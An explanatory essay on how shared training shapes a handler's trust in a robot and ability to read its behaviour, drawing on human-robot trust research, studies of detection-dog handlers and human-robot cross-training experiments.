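# How training with a robot shapes a handler's trust in it and ability to read its behaviour

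## What does it mean to trust a robot and to read its behaviour?

Human-robot trust is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns when people depend on a robot and whether they are right to. In many of the field's experiments, people encounter a robot for the first time. A handler, by contrast, works repeatedly with one particular robot (or animal), directing it and acting on what it does. Handlers get to know a robot through shared training, in which the two practise tasks together, whether or not the robot also learns. This training may leave the handler more trusting of the robot, better at reading it, or both. Reading a robot means correctly inferring from its behaviour what it has detected, what it is trying to do, what it will do next or whether it has failed.

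Suppose a handler sends a search robot along the corridor of a damaged building while a rescue team waits behind. The robot passes three open doorways, turns towards the fourth and stops on the threshold. No message appears on the handler's screen. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The robot has detected a hazard, such as gas or heat.
- Something blocks the path, say a fallen beam that the handler cannot see.
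- A sensor has failed, and the software is treating dust on a camera as a wall.
- The radio link has dropped, and the robot is waiting for it to come back.

Each calls for a different response. The handler has to keep people out if there is gas, find another route if a beam is in the way, and wipe the camera if it is dirty. If the link is lost, the handler may only need to walk a few metres closer. The faults are ordinary ones. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2005 review of ground robots in the field, where failures included stuck robots, sensor malfunctions and communication breakdowns, with 6 to 20 hours between failures. Those robots date from two decades ago, so the interval should not be applied to current ones.

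### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The doorway meets both conditions, since the handler cannot see into the room and people may walk into it because of what the robot does. Two decades later, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, gave their 12 participants this definition to use when rating their trust in a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data.

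Reliance is what the handler does with that attitude, such as following the robot, leaving it unsupervised or choosing not to intervene. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A handler who trusts the robot's stop may still send someone in because a survivor is calling from the room, and one who doubts it may still hold the team back because there is no quick way to check. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

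*Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, opens by defining trust as a kind of reliance. That definition already settles whether trust leads to reliance, which seems a good reason to prefer Lee and See's definition, which keeps trust and reliance separate.

Trust can also be too high or too low for the machine. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the robot is in the given situation. Over-reliance is the behaviour of relying on the robot where its reliability does not justify it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also rely on automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated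 controllers that could have helped them.

A single overall level of trust in the robot doesn't fit the situation at the doorway, because its gas sensor may be excellent while its camera is useless in dust. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A handler whose trust had both would take the robot's stop seriously in clean air but check the camera first in a dust cloud. Past experience can make trust less well calibrated. Ososky and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment with a diagnostic aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 80%. People who had experienced the drop rated the aid as less reliable than did people whose aid had been at 80% all along.

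To draw such distinctions, the handler needs a mental model, an internal account of how the robot works that helps explain and predict its behaviour. The handler can use it to consider, for example, whether the robot would have finished its turn before stopping if the link had dropped, or whether it would have tried to go round a beam if it had met one. Serena Booth, a robotics researcher at MIT, says in Robohub's *How to help humans understand robots* that people will form models of a robot whether or not anyone helps them, and that these models could be wrong. People also form them from little evidence. In a 2005 study that Ososky and colleagues describe, people thought a Chinese-speaking robot knew more about Chinese landmarks than an English-speaking one did.

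### Trusting the robot and trusting one's own reading

Billings and colleagues asked whether trust between people and animals could be a guide to trust in robots. They found 21 articles and one book chapter, most of which mentioned trust only in passing, and they acknowledge that much of this work is theoretical or anecdotal. Most usefully here, they distinguish two things that trust involves, "knowing how a partner will respond" and "trusting one's self to interpret a partner's behavior".

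In the doorway case, the first notion is the handler's expectation that the robot will stop if there is gas in the room. The second is the handler's belief that they can tell why it has stopped. A handler can hold either without the other. One may be sure that the robot always stops for gas but have no idea how to tell such a stop from one caused by a dropped link, so it makes sense for them to check the sensor log before doing anything. Another may think the robot unreliable and still feel certain that they can read its behaviour. The second handler is more worrying, because a person who feels sure of a reading has little reason to check the log.

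A handler can trust a robot, or read its behaviour, and still be wrong. Confidence is how sure the handler feels about a reading, while accuracy is how often such readings are correct, which can only be established by checking them against what was in the room.

The best-known evidence that familiarity can raise confidence without raising accuracy comes from people judging other people. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) asked members of dating couples to predict their partners' answers to four questionnaires and rate their confidence in those predictions. Confidence averaged around 80%, but on three of the four questionnaires it had no significant relation to how well a person's predictions tracked the partner's pattern of answers. People did beat chance, but on a 37-item list of activities they thought they had predicted about 22 answers exactly, when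 they had predicted about 11. In a second study, 40 college roommates who began as strangers made predictions at the start of term and again six weeks later. Their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, while their accuracy rose slightly, which was not statistically significant.

Swann and Gill's explanation is that people become more confident as their impression of a partner becomes richer. Over time they collect a lot of connected information about the partner, and because it comes to mind easily, they feel that they know the partner well. But irrelevant information enriches an impression as much as relevant information does. A handler who has watched a robot stop two hundred times knows how it sways, how its motors sound and which surfaces it handles badly, but very little of that may help the handler tell whether the robot has stopped because of gas or a lost signal.

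This analogy has limits. A study of forty roommates over six weeks could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, and guessing someone's questionnaire answers differs from reading a machine that does similar things in similar conditions. Handlers may also get quicker and clearer feedback than roommates do.

People can be confident in their reading of a robot and still be wrong, though so far the evidence comes from people unfamiliar with the robot. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. When the robot gave no signal, about 14% of answers were correct, roughly what guessing among the six options would yield, yet confidence averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale. When the robot leaned or gestured with its body, accuracy rose to about 44% but confidence fell to 4.2, so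 confidence scores alone would have suggested that the movements made the robot harder to read. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between conditions. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), participants judged what a robot could see, and those who judged wrongly still rated their confidence at 5.57 out of 7, about the same as the other participants. With one of the study's visual aids, those who were wrong averaged 6.5.

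### Predictable motion and legible motion

Whether a handler can read a robot depends partly on the robot. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that people tend to run together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion, quickly and with confidence. The two inferences run in opposite directions, and probability notation makes this plain. Predictable motion has a high value of

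P(motion | goal),

the probability of this motion given the goal. Legible motion has a high value of

P(goal | motion),

the probability of the goal given the motion so far. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | motion) ∝ P(motion | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the motion. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the actual probability of a goal is its right-hand side divided by the total for all candidate goals. Legibility, unlike predictability, therefore depends on how well the motion fits the other goals. In the standard example, a robot's hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. An observer would expect a straight reach, but for most of its length it fits both objects. A reach that swings wide, away from the wrong object, looks odd but reveals the goal early.

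The formalism concerns the goals of a movement. Applying it to the causes of a stop extends it, but the arithmetic is the same. The figures below are invented and give a handler's expectations about two things the robot might do at the door: stop in silence, or back away two metres and turn side-on across the opening.

| Cause | Handler's estimate beforehand | Chance of a silent stop, given the cause | Estimate after a silent stop | Chance of backing away, given the cause | Estimate after backing away |
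|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 10% | 95% | 10% | 2% | 82% |
| Blocked path | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.05% | 10% |
| Sensor fault | 10% | 95% | 10% | 0.05% | 2% |
| Lost signal | 30% | 95% | 30% | 0.05% | 6% |

The silent stop is predictable but illegible. A handler who knows there is gas in the room will expect it, but seeing it doesn't change the handler's estimates of the cause, because all four causes produce it equally often. Backing away is hard to predict, and hardly any handler would expect it even knowing about the gas. But it is legible, because it is forty times more likely under a hazard than under any other cause, so seeing it raises the estimated probability of a hazard from 10% to 82%.

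Very strange motion, however, makes people suspect that the robot is broken or doing something else. If handlers think a faulty sensor could make the robot back away as readily as gas could, their estimate of the probability of gas drops to about 45%. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) ran into this problem in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, so they capped how far their planner could depart from expected motion.

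They also tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Viewers identified the goal sooner and more reliably from the legible motion, though the effect was small. The straight reach matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

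That failed prediction shows that predictability depends on both the robot and the observer, and can change when the observer's mental model changes. A handler who has seen the robot back away from gas in a dozen drills will come to expect it, and the movement will then be both predictable and legible without any change to the robot. A handler can also misread the robot with confidence, because the probabilities in the table are the handler's own. If they do not match what the robot does, Bayes' rule will lead the handler to a wrong answer.

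Later work has kept the distinction between predictable and legible motion and asked what people need to infer. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had people walk towards a robot in a hallway. Participants moved more smoothly when the robot's path showed early which side it would pass on than when it showed where the robot was heading. They also point out that predictable and legible motion coincide when efficient movement towards the robot's true goal would make no sense for any other goal, as when the possible goals are the two ends of a corridor. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) repeats the older warning that exaggerated motion can raise legibility and lower predictability.

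### From shared training to reliance

The case for training handler and robot together rests on a chain of causes:

shared training → exposure → mental model → reading → reliance

One plausible account of how training affects trust has four steps, each an empirical claim that could be false. Practice exposes the handler to the robot's behaviour, exposure builds an accurate mental model of the robot, the model lets the handler read its behaviour, and reading it well leads the handler to rely on the robot when that is warranted and not otherwise.

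Hours of practice do not guarantee exposure to the right things. If a robot never encountered gas in training, its handler has never seen it stop for gas there. Whether exposure then gives the handler an accurate model of the robot is just as uncertain, since the roommates gained confidence over six weeks together but little accuracy. Ososky and colleagues report that people trusted a robot more after watching it in a series of videos than when they had only imagined one. This is evidence that exposure raises trust, but it does not show whether the viewers understood the robot any better.

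Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2011) argue in *From Tools To Teammates* that complete and accurate mental models will reduce both misuse and neglect of robots, which covers the last two arrows. Researchers can test the arrow from model to reading by changing what people believe about a robot while keeping its movements the same. *Influence Of Task-role Mental Models On Human Interpretation Of Robot Motion Behavior*, a 2013 dissertation, took a related approach by giving 120 observers information about the robot's job that either matched or conflicted with the behaviour they then saw. The silent stop shows one way this arrow can fail. A handler with a perfect model of that robot would know the stop's four possible causes, but not which one had occurred.

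People may not rely more on a robot when they have reason to trust it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found strong evidence that people step in sooner to correct a competent robot than a poor one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The proposed explanation, which the study did not test, is that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is plainly about to fail. If so, how often people intervene is not a reliable sign of how much they trust the robot.

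Trust is not in the chain because researchers disagree about where it belongs. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe staged accounts in which trust begins with an accurate mental model, so a handler must understand the system before trusting it. For Lee and See, trust matters most where a full understanding is impractical, and it can develop from a record of good performance even if the handler doesn't know how the machine works. On their view, exposure can lead to reliance through trust alone, without the handler ever learning to tell a stop caused by gas from one caused by a dropped signal. To an observer, that handler looks much like one who has learned to read the robot, until the two kinds of stop call for different decisions.

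## What do working-dog teams show about reading a familiar partner?

The chain from training to reliance depends on a robot's handler being able to learn to read its behaviour, and dog handlers have long had to do this with their dogs. When a detection dog slows beside a parked car, the handler has to decide whether it has smelled explosives, caught the scent of another dog or grown tired. Many handlers work with one dog, so if practice with a familiar partner teaches people to read it, the effect should show up in these teams.

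A dog can show its handler much more than its trained signal. *How Behavior of Nontarget Species Affects Perceived Accuracy*, a study of dogs used in wildlife surveys, describes a Chesapeake Bay retriever that searched for droppings from jaguars, cougars and other carnivores. His trained signal was to stop at the sample and hold still until the handler arrived, but someone who knew only that signal would have missed the difference between his strong and weak responses. In a strong response, he gave a focused sniff, then quickly raised his ears, wagged hard and stared straight at the handler. In a weak one, he sniffed slowly, gradually turned to the handler, wagged moderately and hardly moved his ears.

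### Why the US Army looked to animals

The US Army Research Laboratory funded the review by Billings and colleagues in 2011, when there were few experiments on trust in robots. Experiments with live robots were slow and expensive, and required programming and technical support. Animals looked like a useful substitute because people use both animals and robots to extend their own abilities. Some soldiers also treated their robots a little like animals. The review cites reports of soldiers who insisted on getting the same bomb-disposal robot back after a repair, or who were sad when nobody could repair it. Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, likewise proposed using the range of existing human-animal teams to guide the design of the next generation of robots.

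The search found little relevant literature. It first produced 166 articles, but many concerned animal testing, farming or trusts that provide funding. Of the 22 works that remained, ten were theoretical and most of the rest relied on surveys, interviews or observation. Pets and horses were the most common subjects. Police dogs appeared in one ethnographic study and sled dogs in one master's thesis.

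Only three of the works were experiments. Two compared a live dog with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and in one of these, college students rated a Boston terrier as more trustworthy than the robot. The third added a therapy dog to treatment for substance abuse. None of the three tested whether a handler could tell what an animal had detected. Horse owners who had spent more time with their horses reported trusting and understanding them more, but nobody tested that understanding. The review also mentions the killer whale Tilikum, which killed its trainer in 2010, as a reminder that daily contact with an animal does not make it fully predictable.

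The review usefully divides training into three parts, in which the animal learns its tasks, the handler learns to interact with the animal, and the handler learns to interpret its behaviour. A team can succeed at the first two and fail at the third. A dog may obey every command, find the hidden sample and pause there, but its handler may mistake the pause for idle sniffing and call it away. The equivalent for a robot would be a course that taught people to operate the machine but never checked whether they could tell a stop for gas from a stop caused by a lost connection.

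### Nine dogs and two handlers

In *You Are Not My Handler!*, Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018) tested the same dogs with different handlers. The nine dogs (four Border Collies, four Labradors and a Greyhound) were not working animals, but they had trained in scent detection five days a week for three months. Three other dogs did not take part because they had failed to reach the required standard.

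Both handlers were women of similar build with similar experience of dogs, and neither was a professional. One had trained all nine dogs. The other received notes on each dog's personality and how to handle it, met the dogs on the first day of testing, and then practised with them for about half an hour under the trainer's instruction. The researchers thought that a new handler taking over a professional dog would get at least this much guidance.

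The dogs searched outdoors along lines of 18 house bricks with samples in their holes. In each line, two bricks held tiger droppings, which were the target, nine held droppings from cows or a small marsupial, and seven held an empty vial or nothing. A dog signalled a find by sitting or stopping and turning to face the handler, who did not know where the targets were. Each dog worked eight lines with each handler, giving 144 samples per pairing, including 16 targets.

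With their trainer the dogs had an average sensitivity of 85.4%, meaning that they signalled that share of the targets. With the newcomer they averaged 47.9%. The difference was statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.045). Three dogs did not signal a single target for the newcomer, while three others found every target with both women. The published percentages convert into these counts:

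| Dog | Tested first with | Targets found with trainer (of 16) | Targets found with newcomer (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trainer | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | Trainer | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | Trainer | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | Trainer | 11 | 3 |
| 9 | Trainer | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | Newcomer | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | Newcomer | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | Newcomer | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | Newcomer | 12 | 0 |

About three-fifths of the average gap between the handlers comes from the three dogs that would not work for the newcomer. All three were among the four dogs that began their tests with her. Those four found 12.5% of the targets with her, while the five that had already completed their tests with the trainer found 76%. An unfamiliar handler may matter most when the test is also unfamiliar. But the four dogs did worse with the trainer too, so the weaker dogs may have landed in that group by chance, and nine dogs are too few to tell which explanation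 is right.

False signals hardly changed. The dogs correctly ignored 97.3% of the other samples with the trainer and 98.6% with the newcomer. A dog can score perfectly on this measure by never signalling, as Dog 5 did with the newcomer, so the figure is weak evidence on its own of how well a dog is working.

The study measured the dogs' work more than the handlers' reading, so it does not prove that a familiar handler reads a dog better. An observer walked about five metres behind the team, recorded each signal and told the handler whether it was correct, so that she knew when to give the reward. Neither handler had to decide whether to believe the dog. A handler who knew the dog could still have helped a little, for example by noticing its interest in a brick and giving it time there. But the dogs' own behaviour accounts for much of the result. With the unfamiliar handler, they lowered their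 tails more and spent more time distracted, which the researchers defined as ignoring commands in order to sniff or look at something else. The more distracted a dog was, the fewer targets it found (correlation −0.92).

Other studies look at the dog's side of the partnership. *The Role of Life History and Familiarity in Performance* (2024) tested how well dogs follow a pointing hand. Working dogs responded better to a familiar person than to an unfamiliar one, but the familiarity of the toy made no significant difference. *What Makes Canine Search and Rescue Successful?* (2026) associates better searching with less time left alone at home and with more satisfied handlers. The association with satisfaction could run either way, because a dog's good searching may be what satisfies its handler.

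Jamieson and colleagues also compared only two handlers. The familiar one was the only person who had trained the dogs for this work, and the unfamiliar one was a stranger. Some of the difference may come from the two women themselves rather than from how long the dogs had known them. A stronger design would train half the dogs with each handler and then swap the handlers.

### How handlers describe the job

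In operational work, no observer tells the handler the right answer. The handler has to recognise a change in the dog's behaviour and decide whether to call an alert. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020) describes the consequences of getting this wrong. Failing to call an alert can leave a bomb in place. Calling one when the dog has not alerted can cause a needless emergency or, in a drugs case, an improper search.

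Sucher, Medrano and colleagues interviewed American explosives-dog handlers about this work for *Insights from the field* (2026). They held the interviews at two of the three sites used to trial a national certification standard, while the handlers waited for their turn. To guard against the interviewer finding only what she expected, two assistants who knew nothing about the study also identified themes in the transcripts, and the team compared the lists.

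The handlers said that a dog's responses can be subtle or ambiguous, and that they make judgement calls based on the surroundings and their experience with that particular dog. One said, "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change". The alert is the trained signal, such as sitting, and the change is any other shift in the dog's behaviour, which may be the only sign the handler gets. Many of the handlers therefore thought training was as much for them as for the dog.

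They also described trust as something the team builds in training. Handlers have to learn to trust the dog's responses as well as interpret them. They believed that their own state affects the dog, which becomes frustrated when they do. One contrasted the dog with a firearm, which fires the same way for anyone. He used to lend his dog to another handler, and it worked, but not at its full ability, which he put down to the missing emotional connection. His account fits the results of the brick test fairly well.

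For a handler who screens vehicles, trust matters most when the dog doesn't react to a car, because the handler then has to accept that the car is clear, usually without a second check. One handler described screening about 500 cars, none of which contained explosives. A long day of this work gives the handler plenty of time with the dog but almost no practice at recognising a find. It also gives little feedback, because a handler who misreads a brief sign of interest at a car with no explosives will probably never find out.

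In training, whoever hid the samples knows where they are. In a survey that Sucher and colleagues report alongside the interviews, 90% of handlers said they trained for more than four hours a week. But some of those interviewed worried that routine exercises were too simple, and one described people putting a pound of material in a drawer and having the dog search for it. An exercise like that may produce a clear alert every time, in which case the handler learns nothing about unclear ones.

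The interviews are good evidence of what handlers think the job involves, but weak evidence that they do it well, because handlers' calls were not compared with what the dogs had detected. Some handlers held beliefs about how odours move and go stale that did not fit the research, so long experience had not given them an accurate mental model of everything that mattered. One handler explained a false alert by saying that the dog had never seen that piece of equipment before and treated it as something foreign. She may have been right because she knew her dog, but she may also have come up with the explanation only in hindsight, and experiments elsewhere suggest that handlers' expectations can contribute to false alerts.

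Some failures also happen because the dog never detects the odour, so there is no detection for any handler to read. In the certification trial, dogs had problems even when they only had to check a line of boxes, which suggests that some had not learned the odours properly.

### Can handlers read a dog they don't know?

Martvel, Pedretti and colleagues (2025), in *Does the tail show when the nose knows?*, tested directly whether people can tell from a dog's behaviour that it is near a target odour. They filmed eight dogs from above as the dogs searched a wall with 36 holes for the odour, then cut the film into clips that left out the trained alert and the second before it. In an online survey, 190 people with experience of handling detection dogs watched 32 of these clips, half of which showed a dog searching the part of the wall that held the target. For each clip, they had to say whether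 the odour was there, but could skip it if unsure.

The handlers were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Those with paid experience scored 45%, and those without it 47%. About a tenth of the participants complained that the clips were too short to judge, but they did somewhat worse on the longer ones. A machine-learning model that used only tail movement got 66% of the same clips right. But it scored 0.52 on a measure of how well it ranked target clips above the others, where guessing gives 0.5, so tail movement alone was not a reliable guide for the model.

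This result is discouraging for the idea of a general skill in reading dogs, but the test was harsh. A dog in the right third of the wall may not have reached the odour yet, so there may have been nothing to see. Handlers normally stand behind or beside a dog, where they can watch its ears and hear it sniff. Above all, the experiment did not test handlers on their own dogs.

The tail measurements suggest that this last point matters. Only three of the eight dogs moved their tails detectably differently near the target. Sam's tail slowed down, Riot's swung further to the right and spent more time there, and Bubba's swung further to the left. A handler who had learned from Sam that a slowing tail means a find would gain nothing from applying that rule to Riot. If signs vary this much between dogs, general experience with dogs will be of limited use, and months with one dog could help a great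 deal. No one has yet shown that benefit, which would require testing handlers on clips of their own dogs and of other people's.

Studies of emotion in dogs don't fill the gap. *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu* (2019) found that people learn to recognise dogs' emotions mainly through experience, but with dogs in general. In *Dog–Owner Relationship, Owner Interpretations and Dog Personality* (2022), owners' ratings of their own dogs' arousal tracked the dogs' behaviour and heart activity. But the signs included startling, crouching and bolting, which most people recognise as fear in any dog.

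### How far the analogy reaches

In *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, Lum (2023) makes a case for comparing robots to working animals that doesn't depend on handlers reading their dogs well. Most people have far more experience with animals than with robots, and recognise an animal's limits more easily. They also expect less understanding from an animal than from a person, so they may be less frustrated when it fails. A handler who thinks of a robot as something like a working animal could therefore start with a roughly suitable mental model and better-calibrated trust. The handler would also expect the robot to have different strengths from their own, as a dog is better at detecting a scent and a person at deciding how to respond.

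Comparing the robot to a dog has some merit. Otherwise, people will probably treat it as a person and expect a machine that is good at finding gas to know why gas is dangerous. Someone who thinks of it as a dog will expect a good detector that explains itself badly, which is about right for the robot at the doorway. But this is still an argument rather than a tested result. Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016), in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*, suggested ways to test the model empirically, and Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, were still calling for systematic research on teams of animals, people and machines.

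Three features of dog handling seem to carry over to robots. First, the partners lack a full shared language, so the handler has to infer much from movement. Second, individuals have their own habits, so one robot may pull to the left because of a worn wheel, much as one dog wags to the left. Third, dogs and robots are both only partly predictable. Training makes most of a dog's behaviour regular, but some surprises remain. Lum similarly distinguishes simple automation, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input, from autonomous systems, which may not.

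Animals and robots surprise their handlers for different reasons, though. Billings and colleagues point out that an animal's instincts can override its training, while a robot has no instincts and acts on its designer's intentions. This probably makes a robot more obedient, but it may also make it harder to read. Riders know that horses in general may bolt when frightened, and the fear usually shows. A robot that mistakes dust for a wall stops just as it would for a real wall, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the error, and experience with living creatures won't help the handler spot it.

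An ordinary robot does not become attached to its handler as a dog does. This affects how much of the brick experiment applies to robots, because the dogs themselves worked worse for a stranger. A robot whose software does not adapt to its user will search a corridor the same way for anyone who gives it the same commands. If its handler changed, the team would lose only what the old handler knew, including any skill at reading the robot. In this respect, robots are better subjects than dogs for studying familiarity, because researchers can change the person while keeping the partner the same.

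Cohen, Grimm and colleagues note that dog handlers at security checkpoints often work only with specific dogs, for reasons of reliability and trust, while X-ray operators rotate between machines and expect much the same from all of them. A search robot falls somewhere between a dog and an X-ray machine. If ten robots share a design and run the same software, most of what a handler learns from one should apply to the others, and only quirks such as a worn wheel belong to the individual robot. The soldiers who wanted their own robot back may have wanted to keep using what they knew about its quirks, or they may just have been fond of it.

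Software can also change a familiar robot faster than age or habit changes a dog. Some guide dogs become more prone to pulling, and their handlers learn to expect this and counter it. An update installed between shifts could change what makes a robot stop, in every unit at once, while the robot looks the same. The handler with the most experience of the old version might then be the most likely to misread the new one.

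The oldest part of the analogy is now the weakest. Lum listed as one similarity that neither animals nor robots can communicate in natural language, but a robot can now speak. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues describe how this might help a blind person whose guide dog stops. The person normally has to feel around for the cause, such as a wall or a step, but a camera and vision system with a voice could name it.

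Having a camera system say aloud why the dog stopped would save time and reduce some risk, but the system would report what the camera sees and couldn't detect the dog's reason for stopping. If the dog stops for a bicycle coming from the side while the camera points at a step, the person will hear about the step. The same can happen in a single robot if one program stops the wheels and another composes the explanation. The robot's handler would have less movement to interpret, but would have to learn when the spoken reason is the real one.

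## How does training together change what human and robot expect of each other?

Unlike a dog, a robot gets to know its handler only if its designers give it a way to learn. They also decide what it records about the handler and how that record affects its behaviour. Training together can then change both the handler's mental model of the robot and the robot's stored estimate of what the handler will do next. If the team works more smoothly after training, either change may be the reason. A robot that has adapted to its handler will often do what the handler expects, even if the handler has learned nothing about it.

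### Switching roles with a robot

Cross-training comes from human teams, whose members swap jobs to learn what each other's work involves. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, turned it into an algorithm for a person and an industrial robot. In their task, the person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. People prefer to do even this simple task in different ways. Some like to place all the screws and then have them drilled in the same order, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next.

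The robot plans its part with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choices. It has four components:

- The states, S, are the possible arrangements of the workbench, such as one screw in place but not yet drilled.
- The actions, A, are the things the robot can do, such as drilling a particular screw or waiting.
- The transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), give the chance that state s will turn into state s′ if the robot takes action a.
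- The rewards, R(s, a), give a score to each action in each state.

In many uses of this framework, the transition probabilities describe chance events in the world. In this one they describe the person, because what happens after the robot acts depends on where the person puts the next screw. T is therefore the robot's estimate of its partner. Planning software combines T and R to compute a policy, written π, which assigns an action to every state. Each round of training then has two phases:

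1. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills them according to its current policy. The software counts what the person does in each state and updates T.
2. In the rotation phase, the two switch roles. Each time the person drills a screw, the software adds a fixed amount, r, to the reward for that action in that state.

The software then computes a new policy and the next round begins.

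Suppose the robot starts with a reward of 1 for waiting until all the screws are in place and 0 for drilling the first one at once. If the person drills at once during the rotation phase, and r, the amount added to the reward for a demonstrated action, is 2, the reward for drilling at once rises to 2 and the robot will probably do so in the next round. If r were 0.1, that reward would rise only to 0.1, too little to change the robot's behaviour. Nikolaidis and Shah therefore note that r must be large compared with the starting rewards.

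The person can also learn from the rotation phase. The robot draws its placing actions from T, so it places screws roughly as it expects the person to. If someone who always works from left to right sees the robot start in the middle, they can tell that its estimate of them is wrong.

### How uncertain is the robot about the person?

Updating T is a matter of counting. Take the state in which one screw is in place and the robot is drilling it, and suppose that the person can either place another screw or wait. The designer begins with counts of 2 and 2, as if someone had already seen the person do each thing twice. Each action then has a probability of 50%, and the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the person places a screw on the next six occasions, the counts become 8 and 2, the probabilities become 80% and 20%, and the uncertainty falls:

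−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

The starting counts represent how confident the designer is in the initial guess. With counts of 20 and 20, the same six observations would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.99 bits.

A whole task has many states, so Nikolaidis and Shah use the entropy rate, which averages the uncertainty over them:

H = −Σₛ μ(s) Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

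The inner sum is the calculation above, and μ(s) is the share of time the team spends in state s. If the team spent half its time in the state just described, and there was no uncertainty in any other state, the entropy rate would be 0.36 bits.

A low entropy rate means the robot's estimate is definite, but it may still be wrong. If the person gets tired after the sixth screw and starts to wait, the estimate still gives an 80% chance of placing, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. In this respect, entropy is more like a handler's confidence than their accuracy.

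### The experiment with Abbie

Nikolaidis and Shah randomly assigned 36 people recruited at MIT to two groups. Each person first described how they preferred to do the task, and the researchers then gave the robot, Abbie, a starting policy that clearly differed from this preference. Participants trained in a virtual environment because practising with a real robot on an assembly line or in space can be too expensive.

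One group cross-trained. In the other group, the person always placed the screws, the robot always drilled, and the person rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm used these ratings to adjust the robot's behaviour. After training, participants in both groups chose what they would do, and what they would like the robot to do, in each possible arrangement of the workbench. The similarity score is the share of these choices for the robot that matched its policy. Finally, participants did the task with the real robot and filled in a questionnaire.

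| Measure | Cross-training | Giving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score (maximum 1) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Robot followed my preferences in the real task (out of 5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| Robot perceives my preferences accurately (out of 5) | 4.16 | 2.76 |
| Time in which person and robot moved at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
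| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. The three timings depend heavily on how a person likes to work, so they come from a subset of 20 participants who all preferred to place a screw while the robot drilled the previous one. In this subset, cross-training raised the time spent moving together by 71%. The paper also reports that people waited 41% less, but its own figures give a reduction of 29%. (The reward group waited 41% longer than the cross-training group, which is probably where the number comes from.)

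The robot's uncertainty about the person, measured as entropy, also fell further with cross-training (p = 0.04) among the 28 participants who did not change their preferred way of working during training. In the cross-training group, participants who did change it ended with significantly different entropy values from those who did not. A later journal version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), discusses using the measure to detect human errors as they happen.

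### Who learned what?

Cross-training clearly produced a robot that suited its partner better. It is much less clear that people came away understanding the robot.

The similarity score measures agreement between the robot's policy and what the person wanted it to do, and the person had just spent the session shaping that policy. A score of 0.96 could therefore mean that the robot had adapted fully to the person while the person learned nothing. The robot's adaptation probably explains most of the agreement for the 28 people whose preferences never changed, because the robot began with a policy they did not want. The score would better measure how well people read the robot if they had also predicted what it would do in arrangements where its policy differed from their wishes.

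To explain why agreement matters, Nikolaidis and Shah cite research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less alike. This makes sense for drilling screws, where several orders work equally well and the team mainly needs to settle on one. It makes less sense at the doorway of a damaged building that may contain gas, where a handler and robot could agree that the room is safe and both be wrong.

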